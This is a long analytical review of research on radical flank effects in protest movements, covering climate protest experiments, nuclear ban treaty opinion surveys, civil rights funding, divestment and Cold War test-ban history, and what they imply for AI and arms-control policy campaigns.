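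In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany a news report about climate activists outside the transport ministry in Berlin. Depending on the version, the activists demonstrated in a park, blocked the adjacent street, or blocked the street and were attacked by an angry driver. Blocking the street lowered approval of the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but did not significantly change people's feelings about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group.

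These results are hard to reconcile with a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radical groups usually either strengthened or weakened moderates. They also concluded that negative effects were more likely when the radicals used violence. In the experiments with the clearest gains for moderates, however, the radicals threw stones or injured a guard.

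The difference may come from what happens after people hear about the violence. In real disputes, hostile politicians and newspapers can spend weeks tying the moderates to the violent group, and the police may crack down on both. Participants who read two descriptions and fill in a questionnaire see none of this. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

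### What could explain the disagreement

Sample size partly explains the differences between these results. An experiment needs about 800 people in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. The fracking experiment had about 150 in each, and Kane's had about 64. Kane's result is compatible with effects from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, a range that includes 0.14 but not the original 0.50. Apart from the first British experiment, the smaller studies are consistent with a small benefit to moderates.

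The French experiment can't be dismissed in this way. If participants were split evenly among the five conditions, each condition had about 1,600 people, so a gain of 0.14 would very probably have shown up.

The choice of baseline may be a better explanation. Simpson and colleagues, like Dasch and colleagues, compared moderates beside a radical group with the same moderates beside another moderate group. Neither team tested the moderates alone. Someone who has just expressed support for one peaceful climate group may have less enthusiasm left for a similar one. Part of the apparent benefit of appearing beside a radical group could therefore come from not having a popular competitor. If people in the French control group read about no protest at all, they had no competitor to support, and this part of the benefit would disappear.

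None of the experiments tests this explanation, but it affects how the results apply to AI. If the people running a ban campaign would otherwise have set up another organisation asking for reporting laws, Simpson's comparison is the relevant one. If they would otherwise have done nothing, a comparison with no radical group is more useful, and the evidence for a benefit is weaker.

The German experiment also differed because Fridays for Future is real and most Germans already had an opinion of it. Of the participants whose story put the activists in a park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked the street. Joly and colleagues suspect that years of news coverage outweighed the short report. In the fictional experiments, participants could judge the moderates only from the text they were given, so the contrast with the radicals could affect their opinions more. In this respect, a new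 AI organisation that few people have heard of is more like the fictional groups than a well-known one is.

Participants' sympathy for the cause explains less than one might expect. Nearly everyone in the British experiment cared about the environment, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale. In the fracking experiment, the moderates gained significantly among people sympathetic to environmentalism, though the difference between sympathisers and others was not significant. But Simpson and colleagues found a similar effect among Republicans, Democrats and independents, and Kane found no significant difference by sympathy.

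### Whether moderates should distance themselves

In Gupta's game, moderates who break with the radicals may make it easier for a government to concede. Distancing also seems to increase public support. *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. The presence of a radical climate group increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions did not benefit. Participants saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more, as the contrast account predicts.

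Moderates may not always need to criticise radicals explicitly. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates gained support without commenting on the radicals. Participants read separate descriptions of two organisations with different names and behaviour, so they had little reason to confuse them. Distancing is probably more useful when the public can't easily tell the groups apart.

A history of disagreement doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the fracking story, the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, but the peaceful group gained less there than in the university story, which mentioned no split. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this shared past may be one reason their two experiments differed. It could have reminded readers that the groups belonged together.

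The Austrian moderates rejected the radicals' actions but not their goals. If the radicals in AI policy only circulate petitions, a moderate group has no violence to condemn, so it would have to distance itself by arguing against the ban. That could hurt the group more than condemning violence would, because opponents of regulation could quote the argument whenever the group later wanted a stricter rule, and supporters of a ban might refuse to help it pass the weaker rule it wants now.

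### Effects on the cause and its policies

People who want a law passed need support for the law more than support for the group demanding it. On this measure, the French experiment has the least favorable result for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme actions lowered both support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and willingness to join the climate movement. The more extreme the action, the larger the fall. Because a carbon tax is an incremental measure, this is direct evidence that radical tactics can reduce support for such measures.

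Three earlier experiments had similar results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that extreme tactics by animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protesters reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Identification again affected support, but this time both fell, and for the movement as a whole.

Other experiments found no such damage. Radical tactics did not lower support for climate policies in Simpson and colleagues' second experiment, and the German road blockade did not change support for the activists' demands. The German result may not hold for the wider public, because Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an email list, and their participants leaned further left than Germans overall. Left-leaning participants may have already made up their minds about climate policy, although the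 researchers found much the same pattern among voters on the right.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and the other of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. In both studies, the extreme protest reduced support for the group responsible. In the British study, which asked more detailed questions, it also raised people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it.

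These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because they concern different outcomes. A protest can raise concern about climate change while making people less willing to accept a tax they associate with the protesters. The French experiment deserves the most weight on policy support, which it measured with by far the largest sample. It is also more useful than the rise in concern for estimating how many votes a carbon tax would get.

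This provides little evidence about peaceful campaigns with extreme demands. Simpson and colleagues measured support for climate policy after randomly assigning people to read about a group that wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year, but they discuss only how the tactics affected that support, not how the demand did. Their data are public, so another researcher could analyze the demand's effect. That would be a small but direct test of whether hearing an absolutist demand changes support for weaker measures.

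### Messages against the nuclear ban treaty

Experiments on the nuclear ban treaty use a real demand for prohibition and test whether a government can talk the public out of supporting it. The answer affects how seriously the government has to take a ban campaign.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans. A control group gave its opinion on joining the treaty without reading criticism of it. Three other groups each read one of the US government's arguments against the treaty: that the United States needed its weapons as protection against other nuclear powers (the security argument), that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification (the institutional argument), or that it would undermine the NPT (the norms argument). A fifth group received a "group cue", which appealed to social pressure instead of policy.

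Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, confirmed the main results and added separate estimates for women and men. The table shows by how many percentage points each message changed support for joining the treaty. Without any message, 72.3% of women and 57.9% of men were in favour.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
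| Security | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| Weak institution | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Harm to the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| Group cue | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

The standard errors are about 4.5 points, so the differences between neighbouring numbers are often uncertain. The small rise among men who read about harm to the NPT could easily be due to chance.

Even so, a single paragraph from the government persuaded up to a fifth of the public to stop supporting the treaty. An American government that fears a ban may therefore be able to make it less popular by arguing against it, instead of conceding a limited rule. A poll showing majority support for a ban may overstate the pressure on officials if nobody has yet made the case against the ban.

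The argument that the ban threatens the NPT, a more moderate regime, is especially relevant because it uses the negative radical flank effect as a political message. It was the least persuasive of the government's three arguments overall. Americans seem to have worried more about losing their own weapons, or about a treaty that couldn't be enforced, than about damage to the existing agreement.

In Japan, arguments against the treaty had little effect on support for it. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, ran a similar experiment with 1,333 people. In the control group, 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty and 17.7% were opposed. Other participants read that the treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella, that it lacked effective verification, or that it might compromise the NPT. Another group was told, falsely, that 74%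 of people who had answered like them did not support the treaty. Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group.

The survey's timing may have strengthened this resistance a little. It ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, starting on the anniversary of the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, when Japanese news coverage and public ceremonies focus on the victims. But other polls have also found strong opposition to nuclear weapons in Japan.

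The Japanese case shows that public opinion may matter little to a veto holder with other commitments. Three quarters of the public supported the treaty, and arguments against it did not change their minds, yet the government stayed out, partly because of pressure from the United States. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog suggest that a government in this position might try to recover its credibility through smaller steps, such as mediating between nuclear-armed states, investing in verification or sending a delegation to the treaty's first meeting. Such steps would be a positive radical flank effect, but their experiment measured only opinion about joining the treaty.

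The American experiment came somewhat closer to testing for an effect on support for weaker measures. Herzog and colleagues found that messages against the treaty barely changed people's existing opposition to nuclear arms. Discrediting a ban may therefore leave the concern behind it intact, and that concern could still lead people to support a warhead ceiling or a test ban. But people who oppose nuclear weapons in general may not support either agreement. Respondents had also heard the ban described before they saw the messages attacking it, so the results can't show whether proposing the ban had made them more or less willing to accept a limit.

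### Warnings of AI catastrophe

Some critics of AI ban campaigns worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If so, the campaigns would hurt groups that want rules on discrimination or misinformation, even if nobody disliked the campaigners. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this distraction in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, and participants worried more about immediate harms throughout.

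This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is less informative about legislation, because the headlines described a danger without demanding a ban, and the outcome was concern rather than support for a particular law. Legislators also have limited time, even if voters' capacity for worry is not limited. A committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence may have none left for a bill on hiring algorithms.

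## Evidence from real movements on money, opinion and regulation

Unlike the participants in those experiments, donors to a real movement spend their own money, and regulators make decisions that people can later hold against them. But studies of their behavior leave open other explanations that an experiment would rule out.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines collected income figures for 1952 to 1970 from seven civil rights organisations to test for a white backlash. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists them from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines counted only exogenous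 income, his term for money from outside supporters such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. If those supporters blamed the moderates for what the militants did, this income should have fallen.

Moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically during the 1960s. CORE's and SNCC's income generally fell after 1965. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) puts the movement's increase at roughly five to seven times, with most of the new money coming from white elites and more of it going to moderate groups than to radical ones.

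Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. The gaps are worst for the SCLC and CORE, which would not release complete records. The moderates' accounts were fuller, so the rise in their income is more certain than any claim about how the total was divided among the groups. That rise is good evidence that white donors did not abandon the moderates.

It is much less clear whether the radicals caused the rise. The moderates' income began to climb in 1957, but SNCC, the most radical of the seven, was not founded until 1960. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* summarises work by Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, according to which philanthropic funding of social movements had been growing steadily since the early 1950s. Some of the increase may be a continuation of that trend. News of police attacking peaceful marchers could also have moved people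 to give to the best-known civil rights group, whatever they thought of the others.

Large funders also had their own preferences. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations working in education and law. That policy would have sent money to moderates even if no militants had existed. But alarm about the militants may have led the foundation to favour these organisations, which is the effect Haines had in mind. Funding totals can't show which explanation is right, although letters between grant officers might.

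Some of the moderates' later gains may also have come from donors who stopped supporting CORE and SNCC. An organisation that demands a total ban from the start has no mainstream donors to lose.

Haines's study covers few radical demands. Morgan points out that Haines's argument relies partly on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but the study's income data include neither group. Haines also places King's SCLC on the radical side of his scale, although popular accounts often present King as the moderate who benefited from Malcolm X.

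In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo find that a wider range of goals among black civil rights organisations increased the rate of protest, while a wider range of tactics made the movement more likely to get the policy it wanted. This is weak evidence against the idea that adding a more extreme demand helps to pass laws, but it isn't a direct test, because a movement can have diverse goals without any of them being extreme.

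### Opinion before and after a motorway blockade

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for five days by sending people up the gantries above the traffic. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit research organisation, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on the Friday before. Of these, 1,415 answered again in the week or so afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the study in Nature Sustainability in 2024.

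According to Social Change Lab's earlier write-up, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The same people answered both surveys, so the rise can't be due to a more sympathetic second sample. But there was no control group, so the survey can't show what they would have thought without the blockade. The COP27 climate summit opened the day before the protests began and continued until 18 November. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, which the researchers attribute largely to the summit, and the summit could have raised support for Friends of the Earth as well.

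They therefore looked at which people had changed, and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007). There was no similar link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, though one might expect such a link if the people who noticed the protests had simply seen more coverage of the summit. This is better evidence than the overall rise, but it doesn't come from an experiment. People who followed the news closely that week may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their opinion of Friends of the Earth.

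The effect is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the whole link is causal, it accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. That is roughly a third, or less than one percentage point of the 2.6-point increase. The survey design may also have sharpened the contrast, since respondents answered questions about the two groups one after the other.

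The results on policy are less encouraging for anyone trying to pass a law. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less supportive of climate policies, although the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Three earlier Social Change Lab surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken during protests in spring 2022, found no loss of support for climate policies.

The 2022 blockade data also contain signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified strongly with it. This difference was clear when the researchers compared overall levels of awareness (p < 0.001), but not when they compared changes during the fortnight (p = 0.14). People who follow politics closely tend to have stronger opinions and to have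 heard of more protest groups, which could produce the clearer result even if the protests had no effect.

German readers' comments show a similar but short-lived split. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that for every ten articles about the road-blocking group Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. For every ten articles about Fridays for Future itself, the odds fell by 10% at left-leaning outlets and rose by 4% at right-leaning ones. Coverage of the radical group therefore helped the moderates among sympathetic readers and hurt them among hostile ones.

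A small gain in average national support could therefore hide a loss in sceptical districts. If a bill needs votes from legislators who represent those districts, extra enthusiasm among existing supporters will not pass it.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

A week is too short for politicians to react, and their reactions could easily outweigh a small change in opinion. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group from its launch in 2022 until it announced an end to disruptive protest in March 2025. Critics often called the group counterproductive without saying what it had harmed, so the researchers split the accusation into four questions. The answers below concern Britain's policies for reaching net zero emissions.

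| | Effect on the demand | Effect on the movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | Did it turn people against net zero policies? No | Did it turn people against climate activism? Unclear |
| **Public policy** | Did it harm net zero policy? No | Did it increase repression of protest? Possibly |

Despite its name, Just Stop Oil demanded only that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. The opposition Labour Party had a similar policy on oil and gas, so the group was using radical tactics to support a demand that a major party already accepted.

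Just Stop Oil received far more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but most of it was hostile, and much of it concerned public disorder and crime. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Journalists also gave the activists less space to explain themselves as the campaign went on. In April 2022, 19 of 27 Guardian articles about the group clearly stated its demand, compared with two of 34 in June 2023. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could give a reasonably accurate account of what it wanted.

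Even so, the number of British newspaper articles mentioning the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think the protests contributed. The two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer, which would have produced many articles anyway. But ministers kept bringing the protesters into that argument. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

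In May 2023 more people supported than opposed a ban on new oil and gas licences, but by July more people opposed it. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change, and by February 2025 the balance was back to about its May 2023 level. Berglund and colleagues argue that Just Stop Oil is unlikely to have caused the shift, because most people didn't know what it was demanding. They think the government's arguments about energy security had more influence.

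This reasoning isn't fully convincing. Voters don't need to know a group's demand to dislike a policy that a minister has linked to the group. The recovery in support is better evidence against lasting damage. So is Labour's decision to keep its policy after winning the 2024 election, though this doesn't show that the protests helped, since Labour might have done the same without them.

The evidence on repression is also mixed. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify new restrictions on protest, and police used the new powers mainly against the group. But 63% of the public already supported criminalising tactics such as road-blocking in February 2022, before the group became known. In 2023, only 29% favoured prison for nonviolent disruptive protest in general, but a majority in a 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil approved of its activists' prison sentences. Campaigns that demand a ban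 through petitions and meetings should face much less risk of repression.

### Fossil fuel divestment: a radical demand

The campaign for fossil fuel divestment is a closer match for such campaigns, because it differed from other climate campaigns in what it demanded. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben and 350.org, the climate group he founded, began urging students to make their universities sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Other climate campaigners had asked for controls on carbon across all industries, but McKibben described the fossil fuel industry as a public enemy and wanted to take away its social licence to operate.

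Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied how this affected the wider climate debate in the United States. They explain in The Conversation that they used text analysis software to map the connections between the main people and issues in about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They then tracked how the map changed. An idea that appears only beside a few activists' names is at the edge of the debate, and it moves towards the centre as articles connect it with more people and issues.

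Divestment itself spread rapidly as a topic. Schifeling and Hoffman also found that milder policy ideas, including a carbon tax and a carbon budget, became more prominent in the coverage. Business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg began to discuss the related ideas of "stranded assets", investments that could lose their value if governments restricted fossil fuels, and "unburnable carbon", the fuel that would have to stay in the ground. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the argument, which by then was about financial risk.

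This is more than a contrast effect, because people unconnected to the campaign began making a related argument for their own reasons. For example, a central banker can worry about stranded assets without believing that oil companies are immoral.

Of the studies of real movements here, this one deserves the most weight on absolutist demands. It suggests that a demand almost nobody will grant can bring more moderate proposals into public discussion, which fits the finding by Amenta and colleagues that protest has the most influence when agendas are being set.

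The news articles can show that the financial argument and the idea of carbon budgets spread alongside the divestment campaign, but not how far they would have spread without it. The think tank Carbon Tracker published *Unburnable Carbon* in 2011, and McKibben used the report's figures in the article that launched the campaign. The financial argument therefore came before the radical demand and may have spread partly on its own merits. Preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference also gave journalists reasons to write about carbon budgets.

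The starting date also matters. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says few journalists had been writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade before divestment brought them attention. That is hard to accept for cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The House of Representatives had passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, and the measure was central to American climate politics until the Senate abandoned it in 2010. A study that begins in 2011 starts after interest had collapsed, so some of the later growth could be a recovery.

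More discussion of carbon taxes also didn't lead the United States to adopt a national one. Few institutions had sold their holdings by 2017, and the share prices of the major companies had barely reacted. Of the four results that radicals might affect, the study provides evidence about attention to moderate policies and almost none about access to officials or policy adoption.

Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that a demand can be too extreme to have this effect. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which attacked capitalism itself, had far less influence on the coverage they studied. But 350.org, unlike Klein, had student campaigners asking hundreds of institutions for a decision, and each decision was a potential news story. This difference in organisation could explain the result as well as the difference in demands does.

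### When officials can pass on the blame

*The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) examines government decisions directly, rather than news coverage, using 778 applications for licences to run hydroelectric plants in the United States between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission issues the licences, but states can delay or block them by imposing their own conditions.

Activists opposed some of these plants by filing formal objections, which Grandy and Hiatt count as moderate tactics, and others by protesting, which they count as radical. Protesters generally wanted regulators to refuse the licence, whereas activists who filed objections might ask for measures to protect the river. About 12% of licences faced both kinds of opposition at some point.

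Across all applications, the combination of protests and objections had no statistically significant effect on how long approval took. But the effect differed with how much freedom state regulators had to interpret the law, which the researchers measured with an index of state laws that protect private property by restricting what environmental regulators can do. Where regulators had more freedom than the median, the combination lengthened the wait by 90% (p = 0.003), or 1,526 days on an average wait of 1,695. Where they had less, it shortened the wait by 33% (p = 0.029), or 560 days.

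Grandy and Hiatt explain this by who gets blamed. A regulator with wide discretion is responsible for its decisions, so protests can damage its reputation, and it can end the trouble by satisfying the moderates. A regulator with little discretion can say that the legislature wrote the rules. Elected politicians may dismiss both the moderates and the protesters as extremists.

A second measure gave similar results. Protest helped the moderates where few state agencies were responsible for licensing and hurt them where many were, perhaps because each agency could shift responsibility to the others. The pattern also held when the researchers took only the plants that had drawn formal objections and compared those that faced protests with those that didn't.

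The delay where regulators have discretion is the more reliable of the two main results, because the low-discretion group contained only 187 applications. If 12% of them faced both tactics, the estimate of faster approval depends on about 22 cases. Protesters may also target the most damaging plants, which would take longer to approve anyway. That could exaggerate the delay, but it doesn't explain the faster approval in low-discretion states.

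Across 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, Chenoweth and Schock found that having an armed group fighting for the same cause had no general direct effect on whether a campaign succeeded. This average may also combine opposite effects, since armed groups sometimes helped and sometimes did harm in their case studies. Campaigns with armed groups alongside them also tended to have lower participation, which was associated with a lower chance of success. Few ban campaigns risk driving away supporters through violence, but demands for a ban could drive away scientists or officials who don't want to sign up to one.

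### What carries over to arms control and AI

The evidence on public opinion is probably the least transferable to arms control and AI policy. On a generous reading, the M25 blockade raised support for Friends of the Earth by about one percentage point. An official negotiating limits on warheads, or deciding which AI systems a reporting rule should cover, would hardly notice a change that small. Berglund and colleagues cite Marco Giugni's study of American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995, which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies were already favourable. A radical flank won't give moderates those allies by slightly improving their image.

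Money and ideas could matter more where few people make the decisions. A donation can pay for a treaty inspection specialist or a lawyer who drafts bills, and either may influence officials whom demonstrations don't reach. The divestment campaign also suggests that an absolutist demand becomes more useful when someone restates it in terms that officials and businesses already use. For AI, a demand for prohibition might lead insurers to ask whether they could cover a catastrophic accident, and their answer could support a more modest law on liability or testing. No study has yet shown this, but researchers could look for it in news coverage using much the same method that Schifeling and Hoffman used.

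Grandy and Hiatt's results suggest that it may matter who would be blamed for refusing a measure. A president who can open arms talks alone resembles a regulator with discretion. A government that says its allies won't let it join a treaty can shift the blame to them, and a legislator whose bill must pass two chambers and survive a veto can also blame others. On this reasoning, a radical flank would help moderates more when there is an identifiable decision maker than when many people can veto the measure.

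The comparison is limited, however, because hydropower licensing happens in public, with published applications and a comment period. Nuclear officials work largely from secret information, and much of what AI regulators need to know is confidential to companies. Officials with wide discretion can still feel little pressure if outsiders can't see how they use it.

Another difference is that a regulator's delay helps opponents of a dam, because the company can't build without a licence. An AI developer, however, generally doesn't need a new law before it can train a model, and a state that already has nuclear weapons can keep them while talks continue. Protest that makes officials more hesitant could therefore hurt people trying to pass a reporting law or agree a limit on warheads.

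## Nuclear protest before the 1963 test ban and during the 1980s freeze campaign

Two major Cold War nuclear agreements followed large protest movements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came after six years of "ban the bomb" campaigning, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came after the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. Governments have since released many private papers from both periods, so historians can often see the reasons officials gave one another.

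Those papers make it fairly easy to show that protest worried governments, but harder to show that the radical protesters had a separate effect.

### Who was radical in the ban-the-bomb years

The protest movement grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death.

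The US National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself in a 1957 newspaper advertisement, in which it asked all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, quotes SANE's description of a test halt as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), launched in February 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons even if no other country did. In 1960 a breakaway group, the Committee of 100, began organising mass civil disobedience under the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Spartacus Educational's *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND)*, the split caused dissension within CND, and its chairman resigned.

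| Group | Main demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| SANE | An end to nuclear tests by all countries | Advertisements and lobbying |
| CND | British nuclear disarmament, whatever other countries did | Marches, meetings and lobbying |
| Committee of 100 | The same as CND | Mass civil disobedience, including attempts to block air bases |

CND had a more radical agenda than SANE, while the Committee of 100 had more radical tactics than CND. Because SANE and CND worked in different countries, CND could most plausibly have helped SANE by making Washington worry about losing Britain as an ally.

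### Eisenhower's fear of losing allies

The first concession came in August 1958, when President Eisenhower offered a one-year moratorium on testing if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. SANE and CND existed by then, but officials had worried about public opinion before either group was founded. In May 1954 Eisenhower had told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

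At a secret meeting with disarmament advisers on 26 April 1958, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it wanted to reduce arms. He asked whether refining its weapons further was worth "moral isolation". Dulles sent the minutes to the president with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958).

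This is good evidence that foreign opinion influenced the decision, but the advisers also had other reasons for favouring a halt. James Killian, the president's science adviser, reported that the United States would be ahead in warhead design after its current tests and that an inspection system could monitor a suspension. Robert Lovett and John McCloy, two of the outside advisers, wanted a quick announcement to reduce pressure for a summit with the Soviet Union, where they feared the West would lose ground on German reunification. The Soviet Union had also announced a halt at the end of March, which made it harder for the United States to continue testing.

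Even when Eisenhower expected to yield to pressure for a halt to nuclear testing, he planned to get more tests done first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records a July discussion of growing foreign pressure for a halt, in which Eisenhower said he was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series already under way. All three nuclear powers then held last-minute tests in September and October.

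Neither the April minutes nor the July memorandum mentions SANE or CND. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), the American negotiator Akalovsky recalls big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England and less so in the United States. Those demonstrations were probably part of what worried Dulles about Britain. But many people feared fallout without wanting Britain to disarm alone, and the records don't show whether Dulles would have worried less if the unilateralists hadn't protested.

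### Macmillan's response to CND

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted an agreement on testing but was determined to keep Britain's weapons. His private papers show that he responded to CND with a publicity campaign. *The Misuse of the High-minded* (Wittner, 1991) reports that on 24 March 1958 Macmillan asked a cabinet colleague, Charles Hill, to organise a campaign against the "agitation" and find ways to "exploit the differences between those who oppose our policy".

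Hill recruited sympathetic churchmen and members of parliament, and briefed journalists. In May he worked to limit coverage of a petition by Russell and 618 British scientists, and reported that the press had played it down. The petition asked for an international agreement to ban tests, a demand much closer to SANE's than to unilateral disarmament. The launch of CND had helped provoke a government campaign that then worked against a more moderate proposal. That is a small negative radical flank effect, although the government might have opposed the petition anyway.

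Hill's campaign against CND continued even though CND behaved lawfully. In April, the home secretary, Butler (1958), told Macmillan in *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament* that the first march to the Aldermaston weapons site had been peaceful and the speeches "moderate in tone".

The events of 1961 and 1962 look more like a positive radical flank effect. The Committee of 100 planned to enter American air bases in Britain on 9 December 1961 and sit around the aircraft. Officials warned Macmillan that American sentries would open fire if demonstrators ignored their orders. Police arrested five protesters the day before, and the leaders went to prison early in 1962. In March, Macmillan hosted six women from CND for tea at Downing Street.

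The government had punished the radicals and then welcomed more respectable activists, much as the theory predicts. But the Conservative chairman, Iain Macleod, gave Macmillan a different reason for the meeting, according to The Independent's *US to Supermac*, which used newly released files. He said the women's peace initiative had captured the public's imagination and that turning away "such a very strong delegation" would give a bad impression. The visitors also left with an agreed statement but no change of policy, so in Gamson's terms they had won acceptance without new advantages.

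### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Throughout this period, diplomats had been trying to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The main obstacle was that underground explosions could look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 Kennedy would accept as few as five or six inspections a year, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

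For a time, the demand for a comprehensive ban made a partial one harder to get. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning only atmospheric tests until the two sides had settled how to verify a wider agreement. Dulles privately rejected the idea as politically impossible, according to a State Department record summarised by Burr and Montford. He feared that the Soviet Union would break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. That he rejected a partial measure because retreating from a total ban would look bad is some of the best evidence of a negative flank effect in either period.

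The American part of the delay was short, however. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres. This time the Soviet Union refused, insisting on a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev kept rejecting limited agreements until the late spring of 1963. The delay mattered because the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. But the Soviet government was itself demanding a comprehensive ban, and Western protesters may have had little influence on that position.

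The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war. By 1963, Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would slow or isolate China's weapons programme. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory.

Fallout explains why atmospheric tests were the obvious ones to ban, but it explains the treaty's timing less well, because people had been worrying about fallout for nine years. The missile crisis fits the timing better, and the dispute over inspections explains why the treaty was partial. None of these explanations depends on a contrast between moderate and radical campaigners.

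The moderate campaigner Norman Cousins did influence the negotiations. Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE's co-chair, met Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963, carrying messages from Kennedy. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on a draft by Cousins. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. Khrushchev praised it warmly, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty text in July.

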